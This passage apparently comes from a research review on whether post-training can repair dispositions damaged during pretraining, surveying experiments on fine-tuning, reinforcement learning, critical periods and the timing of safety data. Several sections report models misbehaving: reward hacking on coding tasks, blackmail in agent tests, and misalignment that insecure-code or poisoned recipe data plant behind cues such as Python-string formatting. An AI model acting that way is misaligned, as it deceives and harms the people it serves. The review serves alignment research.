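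Subtracting the control's own decline leaves gaps of about 12, 5 and 11 points after the best repair, but the control received only the first 5,000 repair examples, which both models shared. In a separate test of repair with those 5,000 examples, the gap between the models on long texts shrank from 51 to 19 points. On the harder science questions, answered without written reasoning, the gap grew from 5.2 to 7.1 points because the control improved more.

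This is the best evidence in the study against a simple shortage of data. If the damaged model only needed more examples, one would expect the gap on science questions to shrink at least a little. But this evidence comes from only one amount of data, and that data wasn't designed to teach reasoning. The larger repairs stopped when the Alpaca dataset ran out, so they can't show where the improvement would have levelled off.

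### Can more fine-tuning replace missing pretraining data?

Other researchers have left useful data out of pretraining and tested whether more fine-tuning could make up for it. A model that lacks a skill has nothing to unlearn, unlike a model with a bad disposition. But these experiments have proper controls and use much more fine-tuning data, so they are a better test of how far late data can compensate for an early difference.

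In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) trained four eight-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. For three of them, a fifth of the text was worked answers to problems in mathematics, science and programming. One got a small, carefully selected collection, one a large and varied collection, and one both. The fourth model got none. The team then fine-tuned all four on 4.8 million reasoning examples, and also tried twice that amount on the fourth.

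| Reasoning data in pretraining | Fine-tuning data | Average score afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | Standard amount | 26.6 |
| None | Double | 34.0 |
| Small, selected collection | Standard amount | 37.3 |
| Large, varied collection | Standard amount | 46.7 |
| Both collections | Standard amount | 51.0 |

Akter and colleagues conclude that a model can't catch up through fine-tuning, but their table doesn't establish this. Doubling the data produced a large gain, and the table has no third amount that would show whether the gain was slowing. The gain may also be smaller than it looks, because the 26.6 appears to be an average over several fine-tuning datasets. The same model scored 29.9 with the selected examples alone, so doubling them may have added only about four points. If every further doubling added another four, the model would pass the weakest of the other three models after one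 more doubling and reach the strongest after about four more, at roughly 32 times the standard amount. The model had missed some 200 billion tokens of reasoning data in pretraining, so doubling a few million fine-tuning examples was a small attempt at catching up.

Reinforcement learning didn't close the gap either. After fine-tuning and then training with rewards for correct answers, the model without early reasoning data averaged 37.9 and the one with both collections averaged 56.7. The team reports that the advantage grew at every stage, but the tests differed from stage to stage, so the gaps aren't directly comparable.

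The same experiments also show that a flat curve doesn't necessarily mean a model has reached its limit. The team took the model pretrained on the large collection and fine-tuned it on examples from that collection. Doubling the number of examples raised its average score only from 32.8 to 33.0, and its mathematics score fell by almost five points. When the team used the selected examples instead, the model scored 46.7, so the curve had flattened because of the data.

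### Training until the model stops improving

In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) kept fine-tuning for as long as it helped. They pretrained models with a billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of general text, then fine-tuned them on one of three specialised datasets of about 300 million tokens each: chemistry, music notation or mathematical proofs. For some models, the pretraining text also included the dataset used later for fine-tuning, which made up between 0.1% and 5% of the text. At 5%, these models went through the dataset about 33 times before fine-tuning.

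The team repeated the dataset in fine-tuning until the loss on unseen text from it stopped falling, and they searched for the best learning rate for each model. The models with early exposure still ended up with a lower loss, by 2.0% for music, 1.5% for proofs and 0.8% for chemistry. These differences are small, but a model with early exposure needed 1.4 to 1.75 times less pretraining to reach the same loss after fine-tuning.

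This curve does run far enough to show that the gap remains, at least for a fixed dataset. But overfitting limited how much the models could gain from that dataset. After about five passes, they kept getting better at predicting the examples they had seen but got worse at predicting new ones. Mixing 10% or 20% general text into the fine-tuning slowed the overfitting but didn't close the gap. Fresh examples might therefore still have helped the model that started late, even though repeating the same ones stopped helping.

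The team found a formula for this kind of curve. When a dataset recurs throughout *T* tokens of pretraining, the loss on unseen text from it is approximately

*AT*^(−*b*) + *C* + *GT*^*h*.

The first two terms are the loss on the repeated examples, which falls towards *C*, and the last is the growing difference in loss between seen and unseen examples. The other letters are constants fitted for each share of specialised text. Using runs with at most 5% specialised text, the formula correctly predicted that a run with 10% would start to overfit after about 70 billion tokens. Repair researchers could use a similar fit to distinguish a shortage of distinct examples from a failure to learn. If the model does well on the repair examples but badly on new ones of the same kind, more varied examples are worth trying. But loss of generalisability would produce the same result, so the control needs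 the same test.

With only 3 or 30 million specialised tokens, early exposure stopped helping in long pretraining runs and could hurt, because the model saw the same few examples too many times. The team didn't test whether a model without early exposure could catch up if only that model got more fine-tuning data, the comparison that would matter most for repair.

### Equal scores that come apart later

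Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found that late training could almost completely close the gap. They pretrained models with 135 million parameters on about 10 billion tokens and varied how much of a music dataset they included, from none to one full pass. They then trained every model on the music data until its loss on unseen music text stopped improving, with a limit of 2 billion tokens. The models ended with nearly the same loss, however much of the music data they had seen in pretraining. This held for datasets of 30, 150 and 300 million tokens.

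This may conflict less with Baek and colleagues' result than it seems to. Their models were trained on the specialised data many times during pretraining, whereas these models were trained on it at most once. Feng and colleagues also describe their losses as nearly constant, so the losses could still differ by a per cent or so.

When the team fine-tuned the models on chemistry text, those that had seen more music in pretraining forgot less of it. The difference didn't depend on the total amount of music text. The same pattern appeared when every model saw each music example exactly once, either in pretraining or afterwards. Moving more of the examples into pretraining made the model worse at music immediately after post-training, but it retained more through the chemistry training.

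The benefit also appeared in most, but not all, tests of one-billion-parameter models. With one set of instructions as the post-training data, early exposure did not noticeably change how well the model kept what it had learned while adapting to a new task. With a more modern set that included safety examples, it did help. The team also fine-tuned a finished seven-billion-parameter model on chemistry text and measured how much worse it became at 50,000 of its earlier instruction examples. It forgot about a quarter as much on examples that the base model already predicted well as on unfamiliar ones with the same loss just before the chemistry training.

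To explain this, Feng and colleagues use a two-layer linear network like the one Springer and colleagues analysed. If a feature has strength β in the specialised task, and that task makes up a share α of the pretraining data, the feature's effective strength in pretraining is αβ. For example, a feature of strength 10 has an effective strength of 0.3 if the task makes up 3% of the data, which may be enough for the network to learn it. Without early exposure, the feature stays at zero during and after pretraining. The network then has to adapt features it also uses for other tasks, and later fine-tuning changes those back.

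Taken literally, this means no amount of post-training could create the missing feature. But real networks rarely start with weights of exactly zero, and the models in the experiment did reach almost the same loss. The theory therefore explains why late learning is fragile better than it explains why a repair would fail in the first place.

A gap that has closed can also reopen without any new harmful data. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment on leaked test questions, clean post-training brought back some of the score inflation that had faded during continued pretraining. Supervised fine-tuning raised scores only on the leaked tests, while reinforcement learning also raised them on similar, unleaked tests. A repair curve that reaches zero therefore shows that the data was enough to make the models behave alike at that point. To find out whether the repair lasts, the researcher has to give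 both models the next stage of training and measure the gap again.

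## Repair training that never reaches the damaged behaviour

A large repair dataset can have almost no effect on a damaged behaviour if nothing in it involves that behaviour. Training updates the weights in response to the examples the developer supplies or the answers the model writes. If neither contains the behaviour, more data of the same kind is unlikely to change it much. This is a version of the inadequate-data explanation in which the problem is the data's coverage rather than its quantity.

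### Reinforcement learning and rare behaviour

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer can write a good answer that the model would never produce. Reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only if the model happens to write it. If each answer is good with probability *p* and training draws *n* answers, the expected number of successes is *np*, and the chance of none is

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≈ *e*^(−*np*).

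Suppose training draws 16 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, or 16,000 in total. If the good answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected number of good answers is 1.6, and the chance of getting none is about 20%. If the probability is 1 in a million, the expected number is 0.016 and the chance of getting none is about 98%, so even a perfect reward function would almost certainly have no good answer to reward.

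The same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour. If the model misbehaves in 1 of 10,000 answers, there is a 20% chance that it never does so during training, in which case reinforcement learning can't penalise it. A million conversations with users would still contain about 100 cases. The problem is worse if the behaviour depends on the prompt. A model that cheats only when it has tools won't cheat in an ordinary chat, however many answers you sample.

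For the damage documented so far, the bigger obstacle seems to be that repair training doesn't cover the bad behaviour. Tice and colleagues' worst model chose the misaligned action 51% of the time before post-training, so 16 answers to one of their questions would often include both choices. Reinforcement learning on such questions would have had plenty of answers to reward and penalise, but their safety data mostly covered other behaviour.

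### How many successes training needs

A single success is rarely enough. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, measured how many a model needs before it learns a rare action. In their puzzles, an agent has to get past an obstacle such as a locked chest. The usual tool, a key, works four times in five. But sometimes the lock has changed, and then only a second tool works. If locks change 5% of the time, the probability that this one has changed after *k* failures of the key is

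π = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^*k*),

which is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, the key succeeds with probability 0.8(1 − π) and the other tool with probability π, so switching is the better choice once π exceeds 0.44. Here that means after two failures.

The team trained small language models from scratch on nine million games, varying how often players switched in time. They then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for leaving the room and 0 otherwise. When players in the games switched in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, nine of ten runs with small groups of attempts learned to switch. When players switched in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs did. Training instead reduced the already low probability of switching by between a quarter and a half, because it kept rewarding use of the key.

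One number, which the team could calculate before training, predicted which runs would learn. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches and wins:

Σ [1 − (1 − *qᵢ*)^*N*],

where *N* is the number of attempts in a group and *qᵢ* is the chance that one attempt at the *i*th problem succeeds this way. About 35 successful groups gave even odds of learning, 10 gave odds of about one in ten, and 80 gave about nine in ten. A second success in the same group added little. With the same total of 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned when the groups had 4 or 16 attempts, but only one of ten did when they had 256.

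Rarity therefore did not make learning impossible. With four or eight times the training budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the switch that appeared in 1 of 232 decisions, close to the 15.1 the formula had predicted.

In the earlier example with a probability of 1 in 10,000, 1,000 prompts would yield about 1.6 successful groups. There is an 80% chance of at least one success, but the curve that Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted puts the chance of learning at under 1%. Reaching 35 successful groups would take about 22,000 prompts, or 2.2 million if the probability were 1 in a million. These figures are only illustrative because the threshold is specific to the team's puzzles and training method. A lower learning rate, for instance, raised the threshold two- to threefold. The largest model also had only 85 million parameters.

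The experiment also shows that training can change behaviour it never directly rewarded. The team tested nine pairs of obstacle and tool. Across 210 runs, the model learned to switch tools for none of the pairs in 138, for all nine in 53, and for some in 19. In one run, the model never tried the second tool on one obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The obstacles followed a common pattern, so what the model learned on some carried over to others. A repaired disposition might similarly spread between situations that the model treats as similar.

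### When the model has the skills but never combines them

A model may be able to produce each part of a good answer but never the whole answer. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes having the component skills for a solution from full-solution support, which means that the model produces complete solutions often enough for training to find them. In the experiment, three small models learned to perform each of two operations on five-digit strings almost perfectly. One operation moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. The test problems required two to four operations in a row.

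Some copies also trained on 100 or 300 worked examples of combined operations. All the copies then went through the same reinforcement learning, which rewarded only fully correct solutions. The table shows the chance of solving a new problem in one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

| Model | Separate operations only | Plus 100 combined examples | Plus 300 combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
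| Qwen3-1.7B | 0% → 0% | 6.4% → 45.2% | 75.1% → 98.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% → 0% | 4.6% → 31.1% | 19.2% → 86.8% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% → 47.6% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 96.0% → 98.9% |

Both Qwen models had the necessary skills, but reinforcement learning did not improve their performance until a few supervised examples made complete solutions possible. Gemma improved without such examples. Qu checked Gemma's training problems and found that the model had solved 6 of 2,000 at least once in 64 attempts, although it had solved none of the 150 test problems. Zero successes in those 9,600 test attempts is still consistent with a true success rate of about 1 in 3,200. A developer who never sees a behaviour in testing therefore can't conclude that it won't appear during training.

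Of these experiments, the closest to repairing damage is by Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*. They took a seven-billion-parameter model that solved a particular competition mathematics problem 3.9% of the time, and trained a copy to avoid the correct answer until it never gave that answer. Reinforcement learning raised the original model's success rate to 10.2% when only the final answer was rewarded, and to 92.2% with partial credit for intermediate steps. The altered copy stayed at 0% with either reward, although partial credit did improve its intermediate steps. The earlier training had therefore made the same reinforcement learning fail, but the experiment covered only one problem, and the earlier training had targeted its answer directly.

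Ordinary pretraining also affects how much reinforcement learning can improve a model. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, found that a base model's success over many attempts predicted its success after reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of text rich in mathematics and reasoning to the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model increased the gain from reinforcement learning more than making the model four times larger did. The usual order of post-training may also be a limitation. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning improved the model's first attempts but reduced the share of problems it could solve in 32 attempts. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model improved both. A theoretical result in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, improving substantially on the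 base model takes exponentially many checks of whether an answer is correct.

All these studies concern reasoning and choices in puzzles, not values. Acting on a good disposition is often simpler than solving a mathematical problem, since the model may only have to decline or tell the truth, and most models already do both some of the time. If a model never takes the good action, a few hundred demonstrations might be enough to get reinforcement learning started. Bad behaviour that the training prompts never bring out would still remain.

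### Safe in chat, unsafe as an agent

A model trained by MacDiarmid and colleagues learned to cheat on coding tasks during reinforcement learning and then got safety training on chat-style prompts. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the safety training eliminated misalignment on chat tests, but up to 70% of the original misalignment remained on some agent tests.

The 70% is the highest figure reported, so some agent tests improved more. General plasticity loss is an unlikely cause, because the model learned to behave safely in chat. Either an entrenched feature or a gap in the safety data could explain the result. The damage came from reinforcement learning, so the result shows how repair can miss a setting, but not how often that happens when the damage comes from pretraining.

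Safety may carry over to new tasks less easily than competence does. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) compared learning from a teacher that did its tasks safely with learning from one that ignored safety. The two teachers were about equally easy to imitate on the training tasks, but the safe teacher's behaviour was considerably harder to extend to new ones. The proposed reason is that what counts as safe depends on the task in complicated ways. For instance, deleting files may be required in one task but harmful in another. More training on a limited set of tasks may therefore not be enough to make a model safe on others.

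Behaviour that is appropriate in one context can also carry over to contexts where it does harm. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on answers that were all appropriate in their own context, then tested them where the same behaviour was inappropriate. Depending on the model, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy. Repair data that do not cover the damaged setting could therefore create a new problem in another one.

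Anthropic's work on Claude shows that matching the repair data to the setting where the model misbehaves is not always sufficient or necessary. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts of an AI resisting temptations much like those in their agent tests, but misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When they used responses in which the AI reasoned about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%. A larger set of this kind, with about 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

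Training on three million tokens of ordinary chat produced the same improvement. In these chats, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice. The assistant had no tools and no dilemma of its own, so the format was quite unlike that of the tests. The researchers think the advice worked because the model learned ethical reasoning from it as well as correct conduct.

Format still had some effect. Claude improved faster on the agent tests when the team added descriptions of unneeded tools and more varied instructions to chat-based reinforcement learning. Training on the test scenarios themselves had a more obvious drawback. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on them and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved far more often than the later Opus 4.5 in very different situations. Anthropic also reports that, after substantial progress on the original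 blackmail tests, it found harmful agent behaviour in new simulated deployments.

### Misbehaviour that depends on a cue

Repair training can miss misbehaviour in settings much narrower than chat or agent work. Dubiński and colleagues use the term conditional misalignment for misbehaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 benign chats, and it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time when it had to format them as a Python string.

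The team found the same small effect in GPT-4.1, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 benign chats. It also appeared when the benign prompts came from Alpaca. Other coding cues, such as placing the question in a template for a web application or mentioning that the user was a Python programmer, also increased the misbehaviour.

Conditional misalignment was much stronger when the benign and bad examples were mixed in a single round of fine-tuning. A GPT-4o model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% benign chat gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25% of the time with the Python-string instruction. The team fine-tuned another GPT-4o model on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes and contained poison. When a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none for an ordinary trip.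 Pretraining also mixes good and bad text, so it might produce similar cues, though these experiments tested only fine-tuning.

The difference between 25% and 0.41% is also encouraging. The two figures come from different training runs, but they suggest that the 10,000 benign chats removed most of the misbehaviour triggered by the coding cue, although none of the chats used that format. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) and Askin and colleagues also report reversing emergent misalignment with good examples from unrelated areas. So repair training can affect behaviour well outside the situations in its examples. Whether it reaches the damaged behaviour depends on what the model has learned to treat as a different situation.

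### Telling a gap in the data from an entrenched feature

The toy network used earlier to explain entrenched features can show how the two explanations are related. Suppose it has one bad feature of strength *v* and two switches, *g*₁ for chat and *g*₂ for agent work, so that the amount of bad behaviour is *g*₁*v* in chat and *g*₂*v* in agent work. Let *v* start at 3 and both switches at 1. Training on chat alone minimises

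½(*g*₁*v*)².

With small steps, this brings *g*₁ to 0 and *v* to √8, or about 2.83. It never changes *g*₂, which has no effect on the loss because the training data includes no agent work. Bad behaviour in agent work therefore falls only from 3 to 2.83, and further chat training doesn't reduce it.

If the developer now adds agent examples, training brings *g*₂ to 0 as well, and *v* settles at √7 (about 2.65). The network then behaves well in both settings, but the feature keeps 88% of its original strength, so entrenchment remains after the gap is closed. Chat training alone would have been enough if both switches had started at 3 and the feature at 1, because it would have removed the feature and so stopped the bad behaviour in agent work too.

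Until repair training fills the gap, both explanations predict that the model will pass chat tests, fail agent or cue tests, and improve little with more chat data. Finding the old feature with a probe doesn't show which explanation is right, because repair that never reached the feature would also leave it intact. For the same reason, fast relearning at this stage isn't evidence that the feature would resist better-targeted repair.

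To separate them, an experiment has to include the damaged setting in the repair data. For the insecure-code models, a researcher would start with a repaired model and a control that had the same benign chats but never saw the insecure code. Both would then be trained on more good examples, either as ordinary chat or in the Python-string format. The two sets should have the same number of examples and similar answer lengths, because a superficial difference in length was behind the quick recovery in *An Emergent Mirage*, where 40 good examples had seemed to be enough.

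The researcher would next test both models with coding cues that the new examples didn't use, such as the web-application template, to check that the model hasn't just learned one more exception. Finally, the researcher would run the relearning test on both. The table shows how to read the results for the model that got the coding examples.

| Misbehaviour with new coding cues | Relearning, compared with the control | Best explanation |
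|---|---|---|
| Falls to the control's rate | No faster | The earlier repair data missed the setting |
| Falls to the control's rate | Faster | The data missed the setting, and the old feature also survived the better repair |
| Stays above the control's rate | Faster | An entrenched feature, unless the new examples were still too few or too narrow |

If ordinary chat works as well as the coding examples, the problem was the amount of data and not its format.

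Such an experiment would need far more test answers than the 2,400 used to calculate the 0.41% figure. Even if the improved repair left no misaligned answers among 2,400, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.12%. Finding none among 24,000 answers would lower that limit to about 0.012%.

Before a reinforcement learning run, a researcher can check whether training will encounter the bad behaviour. At a rate of 0.41%, about 64 of 1,000 groups of 16 answers would contain at least one misaligned answer. With ordinary prompts, where the rate was about a tenth as high, only six or seven would. If a run produces hardly any groups with both good and bad answers, its failure to repair the model is weak evidence that the old feature is entrenched.

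## Does it matter when the damage was done?

In language models, text near the end of pretraining seems to influence behaviour after post-training more than text near the beginning. Early work on image classifiers found the opposite. Networks that began training on degraded images never fully recovered, while the same images introduced later did little harm.

The explanations of failed repair imply different effects of timing. If later features build on earlier ones, early damage should be the hardest to undo. Falling plasticity would make this worse, since clean text late in pretraining would correct less of the damage. If failed repair is mainly a shortage of data, late damage should be harder to undo, because only post-training follows it, while early damage is followed by trillions of tokens of ordinary text that may act as unplanned repair.

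The amount of damage left after post-training doesn't show how hard the damage was to repair. Suppose that reading some harmful text early in pretraining raises a model's rate of misbehaviour by 10 percentage points before post-training and 5 points afterwards. If the model reads the same text late, the increases are 30 and 10 points. The late text leaves more damage, even though post-training removed two-thirds of its effect and only half of the early text's effect. A developer deciding which text to filter cares about the points that remain. To test whether early damage is harder to repair, a researcher needs the share that post-training removed.

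### Networks that first saw blurred images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) based the experiments in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks* on research with kittens. Covering a kitten's eye permanently damages its sight if done during a certain stage of early life, but has little effect later. Biologists call such a stage a critical period and usually attribute it to chemical changes in the brain, which artificial networks don't undergo.

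The team trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the photographs used in the warm-start experiments. For the first epochs (passes through the training images), they blurred each image by shrinking it from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. They then trained the network on sharp images for 160 epochs, the same number as the control. If the blur lasted longer than 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up much less accurate than the control, with up to three times as many errors.

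In another version, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but began at different times. It did the most harm when it began around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising fast, and little or no harm when it began after accuracy had levelled off.

The learning rate fell by 3% per epoch in the main experiment, so a network that got its first sharp images after 100 epochs learned from them at about 5% of the initial rate. This lower rate can't be the whole cause, because the effect also appeared with a constant learning rate, with the Adam optimiser and in other network designs. But it may be a large part of the cause, since restarting the learning rate almost closed a similar gap in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*.

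The kind of damage also mattered. Networks that began with upside-down photographs, or with the class names swapped, recovered almost completely no matter when the team corrected the data. Networks that began with random noise in place of photographs suffered, but less than those that began with blurred ones. Achille and colleagues suggest that noise gives a network no information about photographs, whereas blurred images lead it to learn, wrongly, that photographs contain no fine detail.

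To find out what had changed inside the network, the team measured its Fisher information,

E‖∇ log *p*(*y*|*x*)‖²,

where *x* is a training image, *y* is a label drawn from the network's own predictions, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. A high value means that small changes to the weights would greatly change the predictions. In normal training, the value rose steeply at first and then fell, even as accuracy kept improving. The harm from a temporary blur followed almost the same curve.

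Layer-by-layer measurements showed that a normally trained network relied mostly on its middle layers. After 100 epochs of training on blurred images, the network relied more on its top layers, and later training on sharp images did not change this. When the blurred period was shorter, later training partly restored the normal balance between layers. Training on upside-down images never changed that balance. So early training had a lasting effect when it changed how much the network relied on each layer.

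### Why an early mistake can survive

Kleinman, Achille and Soatto (2023), in *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks*, looked for the cause of critical periods in much simpler networks. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several weight matrices in a row. It has no units that can die, and the team kept the learning rate constant, so neither dead units nor a changing learning rate could explain a critical period.

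In one experiment, the input passed through two parallel pathways, and the team temporarily stopped one from learning. Doing this early in training let the other pathway learn all the features, which left the blocked one nothing to learn once it was free, but doing it late made no difference. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) distinguishes this kind of competition from a loss of trainability. The blocked pathway could still learn, but the other pathway had already removed the errors it would have learned from.

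The network's output was correct either way, so its behaviour alone wouldn't have revealed the early interference. *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) reports a milder version of this problem in a network trained on photographs. That network received the left and right halves of each image through separate pathways, and the right half was blurred at first. The blurring changed the network's internal representations more than its accuracy, because the network could compensate by using the left half.

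Another experiment by Kleinman and colleagues is closer to repair. The network had to fill in the missing entries of a 100-by-100 table after seeing 2,000 of its 10,000 entries. This is possible only if the table's rank, the number of underlying patterns it combines, is small. The team trained the network first on a table of rank 10 and then on one of rank 5. After enough training on the first table, a three-layer network made lasting errors on the missing entries of the second because it kept using more patterns than the second table contained. Switching tables early or starting with a table of rank 2 or 5 avoided these errors.

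Depth makes such leftovers harder to remove. In a network with *D* layers, the speed at which a pattern of strength σ changes is proportional to

*D*σ^(2 − 2/*D*).

With one layer, the exponent is 0, so strong and weak patterns change equally fast under the same training signal. With three layers, it is 4/3, so a pattern of strength 1 changes about 22 times as fast as one of strength 0.1. Patterns that are already strong can therefore change to fit the new data before the right patterns have grown.

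But the leftover patterns survived only when data were scarce. When the team supplied 3,000 or 4,000 entries of each table, the early training had no lasting effect, and with 4,000 the network settled on exactly five patterns. With few entries, the old patterns could fit all the data, so fitting the data didn't require removing them. This suggests that an early feature can look entrenched when it persists only because the later data don't conflict with it.

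### Early training and later skills

Language models don't seem to have a critical period for learning a second language. In *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024) trained two kinds of model, with 125 to 137 million parameters, on 600 million tokens of German or Finnish and 600 million of English. Some models got both languages together, and others got English only after six passes through the first language. The models that started English later ended up at least as good at it as those that had it from the beginning. Extending the training to 48 passes per language didn't change the result much.

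The models also forgot their first language quickly once they stopped seeing it, unlike people who emigrate as adults. The team got a human-like pattern only when they penalized changes to the weights that mattered most for the first language, as measured by Fisher information. The models then kept more of the first language and learned the second less well. Constantinescu and colleagues suggest that ordinary language models may have enough spare capacity to avoid the entrenchment that earlier researchers saw in tiny networks.

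To test the role of capacity, Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained small image networks on random labels before the real ones. This permanently reduced accuracy in narrow networks but made almost no difference in wide ones. The narrow networks' lower accuracy persisted even after they had forgotten most of the random labels.

Harwani and Zheng also report that early data harms later learning in language models of 100 million to a billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish ended up predicting English worse than models that started with English. However, the second half was three-quarters English for all models, so English made up 87.5% of all updates in the English-first models and only 37.5% in the others. Harwani and Zheng consider the training long enough, but the largest model was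 trained on only about 1.4 bytes of text per parameter, so the others may just have needed more English.

A cleaner experiment does show an advantage of early training. In *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026) taught a 135-million-parameter model to follow instructions for adding items to a pile and removing them, then list what was left. The task made up about 1% of the training data. They placed it at the start of language pretraining, a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, or at the end. They then fine-tuned every model on multi-step reasoning questions.

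Training on the abstract task first helped most, by as much as 3.9 points on one set of questions. Training on it partway through helped less, and training on it at the end didn't help on average. The benefit of training on it first lasted through billions of tokens of ordinary text. So early data can affect what a language model learns later, at least when the later data don't teach the same skill directly.

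### Alignment documents and safety data

The results for dispositions are different. Tice and colleagues also trained versions of their models that got the synthetic documents only in midtraining, and others that got them in a final billion tokens of continued pretraining. Half of those final tokens were synthetic and half were repeated midtraining text. Before post-training, late synthetic documents of both kinds had a larger effect than documents spread throughout training, although there were only about a tenth as many.

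After post-training, the model given aligned documents throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time, compared with 15.2% for the model given them only in the final billion tokens. Misaligned documents left the model worse than the unfiltered one after post-training only when they were inserted late. This is the most direct evidence that late damage lasts longer.

The comparison doesn't isolate timing, though. The documents made up about 1% of the main models' training text but half of the final billion tokens, so the late documents were also far more concentrated. Each version also had only one run, so a difference of two points could easily be chance.

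In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens, adding safety data from the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. The safety data included harmful web text rewritten to explain the dangers, and conversations in which an assistant refuses harmful requests. In some versions, the team also inserted a special tag into harmful passages. Before the safety data began, the models trained only on text that the team had classified as safe.

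With ordinary sampling, introducing the safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining gave the safest models, both before and after instruction tuning. The differences were clearest after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics, where starting after 20% worked best. The model that never got the safety data was the least safe before post-training.

The best time to introduce safety data changed when the team used the tag to steer the model's answers, by generating several continuations at once and dropping those in which the tag was most likely to come next. Models trained with safety data from the start were then generally the safest, although a later start gave better protection against prompts optimised to break the model's safeguards. Starting earlier also made it easier for a simple classifier to distinguish safe from harmful text using the model's activations.

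In this design, models that started getting safety data earlier also got more of it. Training included safety data for 600 billion tokens when it was introduced at 0% of pretraining, 480 billion at 20%, and 240 billion at 60%. Sam and colleagues point out that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer, so quantity can't explain everything. But every model that got safety data kept getting it until the end of pretraining. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when early safety data stops, or how long early damage lasts once the harmful text stops.

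### The last 500 million tokens

Lu and colleagues give the best evidence that order matters. They started six branches from a model trained on about 49 billion tokens and trained each on different text. The safety branch's text contained harmful scenarios and unsafe draft answers, along with criticism and revisions of those answers. The web branch was trained on web pages, and the other four on more strictly filtered web pages, discussions of values and AI conduct, mathematical web pages or synthetic educational text. All six behaved much alike before general DPO, which then lowered refusal by 24.0 percentage points in the safety branch and 32.2 in the web branch.

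Safety text was the only source that clearly helped on all three sets of harmful requests. The discussions of values contained more explicit refusals but gave no consistent protection, so the safety branch hadn't just learned refusal phrases.

To test whether the order of the training data mattered, the team trained two more branches, each on 500 million tokens of safety text and 500 million tokens of filtered web pages. The table shows how many percentage points each branch's refusal rate fell during DPO, averaged over three runs.

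| Text before post-training | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 11.7 | 33.0 | 51.9 |
| Safety text | 8.4 | 27.8 | 35.7 |
| Safety text, then filtered web pages | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |
| Filtered web pages, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |

The last two branches were trained on the same text, but the one trained on the safety text first lost 36 points on average and the other lost 21. Training on filtered web pages was enough to remove the protection, even though the pages contained no arguments against refusing. If the effects of harmful text fade in the same way, ordinary pretraining may remove much of the damage done early.

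The safety branch kept more of its refusals than the web branch, although both responded about equally to training. DPO moved their weights by almost exactly the same amount, and reinforcement learning on greatest common divisors brought the web branch to 59.4% accuracy and the safety branch to 58.7%. During that reinforcement learning, refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 points in the safety branch.

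The safety branch also refused more harmless requests that only looked dangerous, and it scored 0.9 points lower on general benchmarks. The two models' answers differed only weakly, if at all, in how harmful a separate classifier rated them. The safety text mainly preserved a tendency to refuse, which is narrower than a good disposition.

The effect was smaller when the model had already been trained on more tokens. With the same 500 million tokens, the safety branch's advantage was 9.1 points after 49 billion tokens of earlier training, 3.0 after 504 billion and 0.5 after 4 trillion. (These figures come from the unfiltered test sets, so the first differs slightly from the 8.2-point gap above.) The 3.0-point figure is uncertain because the standard deviation between runs was 4.5 points.

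Late training might have little effect on any model that has already trained for longer, or 500 million tokens might be too small a share of its training. To separate these possibilities, Lu and colleagues shortened the final stretch of training for the 49-billion-token model. The protection was still clear with 50 million tokens, about 0.1% of the earlier training, but nearly vanished with 5 million, about 0.01%. This suggests that the share matters. If the share is the deciding factor, an ordinary midtraining stage is large enough for such effects, since Olmo 3's midtraining was about 1.7% as long as its pretraining.

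### Why vision networks and language models seem to disagree

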